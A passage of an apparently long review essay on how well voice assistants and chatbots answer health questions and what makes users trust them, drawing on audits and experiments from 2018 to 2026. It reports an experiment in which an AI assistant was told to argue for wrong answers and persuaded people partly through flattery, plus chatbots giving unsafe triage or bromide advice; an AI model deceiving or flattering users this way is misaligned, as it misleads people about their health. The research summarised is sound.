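An assistant that mishears the name of a drug can't give a useful answer about it. For *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?* (2019), Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues recorded 46 people saying the names of the 50 most dispensed drugs in the United States and played the recordings to three assistants. Google Assistant recognised 92% of the brand names, while Siri and Alexa each recognised fewer than 60%. All three did worse on generic names, and Alexa transcribed "atorvastatin" as "a tour of staten". Foreign accents lowered recognition by 8 percentage points for Siri and 11 for Alexa, but made no significant difference for Google Assistant.

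The people speaking to the assistants pronounced only 56% of the generic drug names fully correctly, but patients will mispronounce the same names. The assistants also usually responded even when they didn't recognize a name. Siri responded every time, but mistook nearly half of the generic names for something else. A patient who notices the mistake can repeat the question, but one who doesn't may get advice about the wrong thing.

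In May 2020, Hong, Folcarelli and colleagues, in *Voice Assistants and Cancer Screening*, asked four voice assistants whether to get screened for each of 11 cancers and compared the replies with US screening guidelines. Google Assistant's spoken answers agreed with the guidelines 64% of the time, and those of Microsoft's Cortana 45%. Siri only showed web links, and Alexa replied every time that it didn't know. The links shown on screen agreed with the guidelines about 70% of the time, so people who couldn't read a screen got the worst service.

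Other audits did not measure whether answers were accurate. For *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions*, Bérubé and colleagues (2021) played 60 common questions about six chronic diseases to the assistants in early 2021. They recorded whether each assistant gave a spoken answer and what kind of source it used. Google Assistant used expert sources, such as government agencies and medical organisations, for 74% of its answers, and Alexa for 60%. Siri used them for only two of its 25 answers.

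*Voice Assistants' Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023) graded the tone of the answers, most of them from Siri, that 466 smartphone owners received in April 2021. 90% got a direct answer when they asked whether the vaccine was safe, and nearly all of those answers encouraged vaccination. Only 7% got a direct answer when they asked whether they should get the vaccine, and the rest got a list of websites. The assistants apparently answered a factual question more readily than a request for a recommendation, though two questions about one vaccine can't establish a general rule.

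Kaitiaki's *‘Siri, should I take this pill?’*, from New Zealand, was published in May 2026 but compares answers that voice assistants gave in 2022, before the companies rebuilt them around language models. The researchers asked 50 questions about ten supplements, including whether each was safe with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. None of the assistants recognised the word "warfarin", so the researchers said "blood thinners" instead. Patients could do the same only if they knew that warfarin was a blood thinner, and blood thinners differ in what they interact with.

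The New Zealand scores were out of six, but only two points were for accuracy. The other four were for responding at all, using an unbiased source and having good underlying evidence, so a well-sourced answer could be wrong and still score four. Siri averaged 5.8 on questions about supplements and other medicines, which means its answers were nearly always accurate. Alexa averaged 4.5 on blood thinners, so its answers could have included serious mistakes.

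| Audit | Tested | What counted as a success | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palanica and colleagues | by 2019 | Recognised a generic drug name | 84% | 51% | 46% |
| Hong and colleagues | 2020 | Spoke accurate advice on cancer screening | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Bérubé and colleagues | 2021 | Spoke any answer about a chronic disease | 95% | 21% | 76% |
| Kaitiaki | 2022 | Understood and answered a question on supplements | 86% | 96% | 42% |

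Siri's rise from 21% to 96% in a year may not be real progress, because Bérubé and colleagues counted only answers spoken aloud, and Siri often showed its answers on the screen.

### Tests of the current assistants

Today's assistants are much less likely than earlier ones to reply that they don't know, so the accuracy of their answers matters more. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ in February for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. For each of five false health claims, such as that the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe, they asked whether it was true, asked a question that assumed it was true, and asked for a script that presented it as fact. Gemini Live repeated a falsehood once in 15 attempts, while ChatGPT Voice and Alexa+ never did.

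This is good news for someone who asks about a rumour. But it is weak evidence of how well assistants answer ordinary questions, such as whether to take a missed pill late, because the answers to those aren't on a list of known falsehoods. An assistant that refused to discuss health at all would also have had a perfect score. Even if the 15 attempts were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%.

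A model may also give different advice when a case is spoken rather than typed. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, gave six audio models 170 patient descriptions, either as text or in synthetic voices, and asked whether the patient needed surgery. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery for 26.5% of the typed cases but only 5.3% of the spoken ones. DeSTA2.5 recommended it more often for spoken cases (89%) than for typed ones (54%). Recommendation rates also differed by up to 12 percentage points depending on how old the speaker sounded.

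Tam and Chen compared how often six AI models recommended surgery when given the same cases in text and in speech. When the models had to name a likely disease before deciding, the difference fell below five percentage points for five of them but grew from four to nearly twelve for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations were correct, so it can't show that speech made the advice worse. But when the same case gets opposite answers in text and in speech, one of them must be wrong. None of the six models was a finished consumer assistant, and all are now at least a year old.

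Tests with typed questions give more evidence about the quality of medical advice. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. About half the answers were inaccurate and incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Chatbots' sources are still a weakness this autumn. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how six chatbots, asked about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, directed users to potentially misleading information from private clinics. Readers can see which website an answer links to, but a spoken answer may never mention the clinic.

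OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its replies to 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, or 960 replies in all. For each case, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In 52% of the emergencies, it chose a less urgent option than the patient needed. It was also more likely to give less urgent advice when users, or their friends and family, played the symptoms down, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*.

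OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health this way. The company said it had designed the product for follow-up questions that add context, while the test allowed a single reply (Advisory Board, 2026). This criticism is fair where the first message lacked an important fact, but it doesn't explain all the failures. The chatbot already had the information it needed in one asthma case, where TechTarget noted that it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

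### What people did with spoken answers in 2018

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) let people ask questions in their own words and then recorded what they would do. Between December 2017 and February 2018, 54 people came to a university laboratory in Boston for an hour each. They worked on two problems about medicines and one emergency with each of the three assistants. In one scenario, the participant has a headache but also asthma, a nut allergy and a prescription for a blood thinner. In another, a friend at dinner complains that she can't breathe properly, and her face looks puffy.

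After the participant read the scenario, a researcher took it away and left only a card with the difficult words, such as drug names. The participant then had five minutes to find out what to do. Alexa and Google Assistant ran on small speakers without screens. Siri ran on an iPad, where participants could open the web links it displayed, so its results do not come from voice alone.

A doctor and a pharmacist rated the harm that each action proposed by a participant could cause. They gave 0 for no harm, 1 for a mild injury, 2 for an injury that would affect the person's abilities or quality of life, 3 for an injury that would severely affect them, and 4 for death. They assumed the worst case, including that the person might repeat the action over time.

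The participants attempted 394 tasks and gave up or ran out of time on 226 of them. (The paper's text once gives this number as 266, but its table and percentages show this is a misprint.) They reached a decision on the other 168. Of those decisions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused a death. Potentially harmful decisions were more common in problems with medicines (34%) than in emergencies (19%), but nine of the ten in emergencies were potentially fatal.

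One case involved OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that can stop breathing when combined with alcohol. A participant told Siri they were taking it for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. and named it after the back pain. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until 10 p.m., a decision the raters judged potentially fatal. Siri had given no medical advice, so an audit of its medical knowledge would not have revealed the danger.

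Bickmore and colleagues traced the causes of 44 of the 49 harmful decisions. They attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the participant alone and 11 to both. Most commonly, in nine cases, the participant left out part of the scenario and got a correct answer to the incomplete question. In seven cases the question was complete but the answer was partial, and in six the assistant gave incorrect information. One participant received a correct answer from Google Assistant that was too long to follow by ear.

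In 24 of the 44 cases, the participant began with a complete and correct question. Some then made the question worse because the assistant had failed to understand it. One participant described a man who had held his chest and fallen. Siri misheard, and the participant then asked only what to do "if a guy falls down". Based on the web pages that came up, the participant suggested keeping the man still and pressing on any bleeding, which would not help with a heart attack.

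Others split a question into simpler ones whose answers didn't tell them what they needed to know. One participant who wanted to know whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, asked Alexa to define each word. Both definitions were right, but neither mentioned the other substance, and the participant concluded that the combination was safe.

### Why the most trusted assistant led to the most harm

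Participants rated their trust in each assistant from 1 to 7. They trusted Siri most, but it also led to the most harmful decisions. The table combines the ratings with the outcomes.

| | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 129 | 129 | 136 |
| Tasks that ended in a decision | 100 | 57 | 11 |
| Potentially harmful decisions | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| Potentially fatal decisions | 18 | 7 | 2 |
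| Harmful decisions per task | 21% | 16% | 1% |
| Harmful decisions per decision | 27% | 35% | 18% |
| Median trust, out of 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Siri led to more harmful decisions than Google Assistant because it more often gave people something to act on. Of the decisions people reached, 27% were harmful with Siri and 35% with Google Assistant. If Siri had led to decisions as rarely as Google Assistant did, the same 27% rate would have produced about 15 harmful decisions instead of 27. This doesn't prove that Siri's answers were safer, because a larger share of the decisions made with Siri were potentially fatal (18%, compared with 12% for Google Assistant), and with so few decisions, chance could explain both differences.

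Alexa looks safest in the table because it seldom answered, which is also why it did badly in the audits. Neither the number of harmful decisions nor the number of answers is therefore enough by itself to rank assistants. An assistant that never answered would cause no harmful decisions by this count, but it also wouldn't help someone whose friend can't breathe.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to the assistants that were more useful to them. They reached a harmless decision in 57% of tasks with Siri, 29% with Google Assistant and 7% with Alexa, the same order as their ratings. But their overall trust in Siri couldn't help them tell which of its answers were dangerous. They said they trusted it because it showed its sources and displayed what it had heard, yet more than a quarter of their decisions with it were potentially harmful. A rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't prove overtrust by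 itself. The 27 potentially harmful decisions are better evidence, because in each one someone was ready to act after consulting Siri.

These percentages don't show how often spoken advice injured people, even in 2018. The raters assumed the worst case, and Bickmore and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote scenarios beyond the assistants' abilities. Only eight participants used an assistant regularly. Participants couldn't call a doctor, and no comparison group worked without an assistant, so some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided. Other features of the experiment favored the assistants. It excluded people who weren't native speakers, because the assistants understood so little of what they said, and 52 of the 54 participants had adequate health literacy.

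### People who consult a language model

A much larger experiment did include people who worked without a chatbot, though those who used one typed rather than spoke. In the autumn of 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by three doctors (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the illnesses they had considered.

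Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. When the models received the complete scenarios directly, they identified a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the models identified a relevant illness in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

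The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant illness and chose the right action about as often. For these scenarios and models, using a chatbot had no measurable benefit, even though the chatbots could identify the right answer nearly every time.

The three models mentioned a relevant illness in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. This drop of about 26 percentage points occurred because the models didn't have the facts or didn't use them properly. In at least 34% of conversations, the model mentioned a relevant illness but the person left it out of their final answer.

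Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. The models made mistakes too. When two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.2 illnesses, of which 34% were correct. Of the illnesses users then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if users had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

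An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* found it somewhat misleading to compare people with models working "alone", because someone with expertise had probably written the models' questions. The models did have the advantage of receiving every detail the doctors had written down, so the 95% poorly predicts how well the same model would do with a patient who rambles or forgets. But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between the chatbot users and the control group, since both had read the same scenarios.

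The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of testing assistants with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models that played patients, the models named a relevant illness in 61% of cases, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Scores from the simulated payment calls may be too high for similar reasons.

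People with medical training can gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Perhaps the students knew which symptoms to mention and could recognise a good suggestion, while a parent with a sick child may be unable to do either.

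All of these experiments asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. Someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully than a person who has read about it, or may panic and describe it worse. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of how people respond to chatbots' advice on symptoms also measured mostly intentions and seldom what people did. In the experiments it covers, people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less often than a doctor's.

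### Whether better models have solved the problem

The models in that experiment date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Whether users benefit may depend on whether the problem is an incomplete question or a misread answer.

A model can make up for an incomplete question by asking for the missing details, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients to show how much this helps. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final diagnosis. Most medical tests of language models leave out this questioning and present all the important facts in order. Siri and Alexa could hardly hold a conversation in 2018, but a current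 assistant can remember that the man who fell was holding his chest and can ask whether he is breathing.

Wording affects the answer even when the facts are complete. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave 12 models the same cases in clinical language and in two versions of a patient's own words. All the cases were text, so "voice" in the title refers to wording. Average accuracy fell from 63.5% with clinical language to 54.6% and 53.1% with the two patient versions. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of smaller ones. Even the largest was small compared with the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, so the best current models may lose less accuracy.

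Very short questions are harder still, and people are especially likely to ask them aloud when their hands are busy. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) studied questions people asked while caring for a wound. One participant, while washing their hands, asked only "Do I do it?" Seven models gave faulty answers 68% of the time when given only what had just happened in the interaction. With the full procedure and the patient's aftercare leaflet, the figure fell to 55%, and 39% of the best model's answers were still faulty.

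Having the procedure in front of them also made the models more likely to give the next step too early. When asked about hand washing, for example, a model moved on to the next step although nothing indicated that the washing was finished. An assistant with a camera might be able to tell whether the user had finished, but a smart speaker would have to ask.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested how well several versions of ChatGPT judged the urgency of care needed in written cases. Newer models did not improve overall, although models that reason before answering got better at recognising when people could look after themselves. The best version, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. All of these versions are older than the ones people use today, but more recent results from ChatGPT Health suggest that the problem had not gone away by early 2026.

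Misread answers are harder to fix by improving the model. A better model can offer one clear recommendation instead of two or three possible illnesses, which might have helped many of the people in the British experiment, but it cannot make someone follow the recommendation. Speech adds to the problem because the listener can't reread a warning. Researchers could test whether current assistants have overcome this by repeating the British experiment with Alexa+ or ChatGPT's voice mode, again including a group that uses neither.

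### A poisoning after typed advice

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old man who became ill after such a misunderstanding. He had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He asked ChatGPT, by typing rather than by voice, and read that bromide could replace chloride. He then ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months.

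A man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal, and he spent three weeks in hospital. He had studied nutrition at college, which may have given him the confidence to experiment on himself. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical products, but telling a user so is harmless if the question is about cleaning and dangerous if it is about food. A chatbot can tell the difference only if the user mentions the purpose or the chatbot asks.

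In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question, and none repeated the mistake. He now worries more about what their answers leave out. His retest can't show whether OpenAI corrected this specific answer or whether newer models are more accurate about bromide.

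## What raises and lowers trust in a voice assistant

Trust protects a user only if it rises and falls with the assistant's reliability. Mistakes lower trust, but a harmless delay can lower it more than false information does. A doctor's name or a chatty manner raises trust without improving the answers. People may keep following an assistant that is wrong every time unless someone tells them the right answers. The evidence on mistakes and the doctor's name comes from voice assistants, while most of the rest comes from text chatbots.

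### Which mistakes cost the most trust

Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 failures from 107 people who used Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant at least once a week. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, from not waking up to giving false information, and interviewed 12 other users. They then asked 268 people to read 12 short descriptions, one of each kind of failure, and imagine that an assistant they had used before had just made that mistake. After each description, participants rated from 0 to 100% their confidence that the assistant could generally respond accurately to commands.

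The table shows the average ratings for seven of the 12 kinds, with an example of each.

| Failure | Example | Confidence in the assistant's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, it gives the founding date of the whisky company | 62.6% |
| Activates uninvited | Interrupts a conference call | 57.9% |
| Cuts the user off | Multiplies only three of the four numbers | 48.7% |
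| False information | Gives a closing time that is an hour and a half too late | 44.0% |
| Mishears a word | Gives the weather in Marietta, Georgia, instead of Murrieta, California | 42.3% |
| Misses the wake word | Doesn't respond to a request for a timer | 41.2% |
| Keeps listening too long | The user gives up and turns off the lights by hand | 38.5% |

People seem to have judged the mistakes partly by how much time they wasted. The two lowest scores followed failures in which the assistant did nothing, even though such failures can't send a payment to the wrong person. Mishearing a name is far more dangerous in a payment than missing the wake word, but the two mistakes lowered confidence in the assistant by about the same amount.

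Participants were most forgiving when their request had more than one reasonable meaning, because they could see why the assistant had misunderstood and tended to blame their own wording. That is reasonable when a question about a fighter gets an answer about whisky. But "send Anna 200 dollars" is just as ambiguous if the user knows two Annas, and an assistant that picks one without asking could lose the user the whole sum. If people forgave this mistake as readily, they would go on trusting an assistant that could easily repeat it. Nobody in the survey had lost money, though, and someone who had might be less forgiving.

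Participants also rated how confident they were that the assistant would not harm its users, and these ratings matched the danger of the error more closely. Confidence was lowest after false information, at 53.6%, compared with 61.8% after a missed wake word. Participants apparently saw a difference between an assistant that fails to help and one that misleads, even though it barely affected their ratings of the assistant's competence.

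These percentages can't show whether people trusted the assistant too much or too little, because someone who is 44% confident that it is "generally capable" is not estimating how often it succeeds.

### From playing a song to sending money

After each failure, participants rated how much they would trust the assistant with three tasks, from 1 ("I do not trust it at all") to 5 ("I completely trust it"). The average rating was 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a coworker and 1.56 for transferring money.

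These scores don't show how much the failures lowered trust. Participants gave every score just after reading about a failure, and nobody rated an assistant that had worked properly. Many might have refused to let any voice assistant transfer money, even without reading about a failure.

The differences between the tasks are more informative, because they suggest that these users didn't base all their scores on one general impression of the assistant. But people may give transfers a low score because a mistake would cost more, even if they don't expect more errors.

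Competence also mattered more relative to good intentions when money was involved. Baughan and colleagues tested how well three ratings predicted trust with each task: the assistant's ability, its harmlessness, and whether its makers had designed it to do what users ask. The coefficient for this last rating was nearly as large as the one for ability for songs (0.043 against 0.048), but less than a quarter as large for money transfers (0.017 against 0.076).

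### Coming back after a failure

In the interviews, people often stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong, kept using it for easier ones, and later tried the difficult task again. One participant said that if the assistant brought up the wrong contact, they would tap the name by hand the next couple of times, then try the assistant again one day while walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another had trouble finding a sweater through the assistant, so they searched for sweaters themselves and used the assistant for groceries.

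Someone holding keys may be sensible to try a voice assistant again even if they trust it no more than before, because voice is more useful when one hand is full. Their reasoning is weaker if they try again because the assistant has played a lot of music correctly in the meantime.

Playing music correctly is poor evidence that an assistant can transfer money reliably, because the tasks only partly overlap. Both require the assistant to hear and interpret a request, so one that keeps mishearing a musician's name may well mishear a payee's. But playing a song doesn't test whether the assistant would get the amount right, choose the right account or avoid paying twice. Even if it failed equally often at both tasks, it would have to play about 1,200 songs in a row correctly to show with 95% confidence that it was reliable enough for the unchecked $200 transfer to Anna.

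The evidence that easy tasks restore trust is thin. It comes from 12 people's accounts of their own behaviour, and the survey did not follow anyone over time. Baughan and colleagues also recruited people who still used voice assistants, so they would have missed anyone who had given up for good. They cite earlier research in which people limited themselves to simple commands after repeated failures, and some stopped using their assistants altogether.

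A failure can also lower trust without changing what people do. In a robot experiment that Baughan and colleagues describe, participants rated a robot that moved erratically as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not affect whether they complied with its requests.

### A doctor's name and a friendly manner

People can judge an assistant by its manner before they have seen it make any mistakes. *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults* (Zhong and Ma, 2022) tested this with 106 people aged 61 to 84 in Panzhihua, China, none of whom had used a smart speaker before. Participants read out scripted questions about food, exercise and colds, and a hidden operator played recorded answers through a speaker.

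Each participant spoke to two assistants. One was called Xiao Li, a typical name for a Chinese voice assistant, and had an ordinary job. The other was "Doctor Li", whose cartoon portrait and introduction card gave her a medical background. Both gave answers with the same content, but participants rated their trust in Doctor Li's ability at 4.25 and in Xiao Li's at 3.78 on a five-point scale. Trust in their integrity differed by about as much. One participant explained that Doctor Li "graduated from a medical university and has experience".

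One answer was that people should not eat lamb and chestnuts together. Zhong and Ma say they adapted the script to traditional Chinese beliefs about diet, but Doctor Li's title did not make that advice any more accurate. Participants encountered both assistants, so the contrast was easy to notice, which may have exaggerated the effect. Of the 38 people interviewed afterwards, six said they found Doctor Li more trustworthy, and two saw no difference.

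Half of the participants heard plain answers, and the other half heard a chattier version with encouragement and small talk. Participants rated the chatty assistant higher for ability, 4.20 against 3.83. Friendliness may not explain the whole difference, because the chatty assistant may also have seemed better informed. When asked whether tomatoes were good for diabetes, it added that it knew many other suitable foods.

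The benefit of small talk may depend on the task and the user. In this experiment, it made the largest difference to people who never used digital devices, although there were only 11 of them. Zhong and Ma cite a shopping experiment that found nearly the opposite. A sociable assistant increased trust among older people skilled at using the internet, while a businesslike one served the less skilled better. They also cite research suggesting that small talk helps in healthcare but contributes little to financial transactions, so it may build less trust in a banking assistant than in a health assistant.

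Zhong and Ma recommend a sociable style and a medical background to increase older people's trust. That would help if the assistant were accurate and people were avoiding it without good reason. If the assistant gave bad advice, the same design would lead more people to follow that advice.

A human face on a screen can also raise trust. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed 80 students still images of a medical chatbot, with no voice. The chatbot appeared as a human face, a cartoon person or an abstract icon. It either acknowledged the user's worries or gave the same medical information in neutral language. The students trusted it most when it had a human face and sympathetic wording.

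Ouyang and colleagues also tracked where the students looked. Students spent about 13% less time looking at the chatbot's words with the human face on screen than with the abstract icon, after adjustment for the size of the text area. The face thus increased trust while drawing attention away from the words, the only part of the screen that could show whether the advice was any good. But students spent more time looking at the text when it included sympathetic wording. A speaker without a screen can't show a face, but it can easily use sympathetic wording.

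The evidence about the voice itself is patchier. Zhong and Ma cite research in which people trusted happy-sounding machines more, while Baughan and colleagues cite a study in which a voice assistant's gender made no difference to trust. In the survey on trust in health assistants described earlier, human-like qualities mattered much less than usefulness. In the benchmarks, sound quality did not predict competence.

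### Confident wording, warmth and wrong answers

A medical title or a cheerful voice would do little harm if people could recognise bad advice when they heard it. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 written chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers classed the advice as accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five, but did not have a clinician check it.

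On a seven-point scale, participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice. Even so, between 11% and 36% of them thought inaccurate advice was accurate, depending on the advice. The most convincing inaccurate advice was that a headache with visual disturbance was due to eye strain or dehydration. The least convincing was that heartburn was never dangerous, which many people know to be false. Participants would probably find it harder to spot a wrong dose.

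Confident wording made little difference to how confident the replies sounded. On average, participants rated the confidently worded replies 4.9 out of 7 and the tentative ones 5.0. However, the accurate replies averaged 5.4 and the inaccurate ones 4.0, perhaps because participants thought a reply sounded confident when they agreed with it. Still, some wrote that words such as "probably" and "maybe" had reduced their trust. The study could not test pitch and pace, which can also convey confidence in a spoken answer.

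Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Depending on the conversation, 50% to 89% said they would seek one after advice with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after advice without one. These ranges are hard to compare because the conversations with and without disclaimers also differed in the complaint and the accuracy of the advice. The results on wording have the same problem, so both sets of results are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

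In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran such an experiment on warmth, again only in text. They gave 199 people six factual questions and randomly assigned each person to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Both chatbots answered half of the questions correctly. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

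When the chatbot was wrong, people who used the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer. But warmth had no significant effect on how often they checked or on how many questions they got right. Both results are possible because each question had three wrong options, so a person who picked the chatbot's wrong answer instead of a different wrong answer agreed with it more but scored no worse. Across correct and incorrect answers combined, warmth had no significant effect on agreement.

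The comparison may understate the effect of warmth, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. Yazan and colleagues also cite one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

Habit explained much more of the checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general opened fewer websites. The chatbot's accuracy made no measurable difference to whether they checked. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check, but they measured trust after the six questions, so using the chatbot may have influenced that trust.

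People who checked with another AI tool got more answers right, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so websites may be more useful for checking a medicine's official leaflet.

### Spoken answers without visible sources

Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and others in which people found information more credible in a conversation than as static text, and were worse at spotting errors in the conversation. Speech could add to this effect because listeners can't reread it. The other experiments here can't test that, since Zhong and Ma used only spoken answers and the rest used only text or images.

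Text chatbots can at least include links to their sources, but they may rarely do so. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed how users replied to checkable claims or recommendations in 368,644 exchanges, most of them with ChatGPT and similar text chatbots. The chatbot's answer referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but only 1.33% of the answers included a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some sources that users saw on screen.

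Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The records don't show whether they checked the other answers elsewhere, so they may not have accepted all of them. Users generally questioned answers more often when those answers referred to authority, so such references didn't seem to discourage questioning. Biswas and Lin can't tell whether the references caused the increase, because people may simply question answers about contested subjects more.

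On a speaker without a screen, even an answer that names its source is hard to check, because the listener has to find the right page on another device. Showing sources also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the 2018 experiment, people trusted Siri partly because it showed sources, yet Siri led to the most harmful decisions. Biswas and Lin cite other experiments in which access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when they supported the answer only weakly.

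### When the assistant is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported four experiments on whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. All four used text. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Participants did not know that the researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for.

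In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind in that last conversation.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant had been right every time | Right half of the time | Wrong every time |
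|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had answered correctly with high confidence | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly with high confidence | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who never learned the right answers followed a consistently wrong assistant about as often as a consistently right one. The difference between 38% and 48% in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Participants who did learn the right answers relied on the wrong assistant much less, although 61% of them still switched to its answer when they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance, so the assistant's influence probably explains only part of the 61%.

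Feedback also had a drawback. In the third row, the assistant earned people's trust with four correct answers and then argued for a wrong one. Of the participants, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been very confident about. They had judged the assistant's record accurately, but that record did not predict whether its next answer would be correct.

In the experiments where people were unsure of the answer to the last question, those without feedback relied on the assistant heavily from the start, and a record of correct answers did not increase their reliance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in such assistants and seldom gain it. The evidence that people seldom gain trust is less clear. In the last experiment, which gave feedback, one analysis found no significant increase in persuasion after four correct answers, but another found a rise from 74% to 90%.

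People had some ability to tell false claims from true ones. In conversations without feedback about questions they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But they didn't use their doubts about one answer to judge the next. In the first experiment without feedback, participants rated the consistently wrong assistant as making more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often.

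Earlier experiments with human advisers had more encouraging results, perhaps because of the form of the answers. Jones and colleagues describe a study in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to recognise good advisers without feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but a wrong answer to a question with two options reveals much less about the adviser. Similarly, someone who hears "I'll pay your phone bill of 4,000 dollars" will probably notice a mistake, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and hears "yes" has nothing to compare the answer with.

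The assistant's skill at arguing also mattered. Among people who had been confidently right, conversation changed their answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line recommendation. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion even after Jones and colleagues controlled for the other tactics, which fits the result for the chatbot that said "Amazing question!". But they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been what persuaded people.

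These experiments can't be used to predict how often people follow a voice assistant's mistakes at home, because Alexa and Siri aren't normally instructed to defend wrong answers and most participants were American psychology students with nothing at stake. The result about feedback is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on why the assistant is wrong. People hear at once when an assistant plays the wrong song, but they often find out late or never that a payment or health answer was wrong.

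## Who gave the order and who bears the loss

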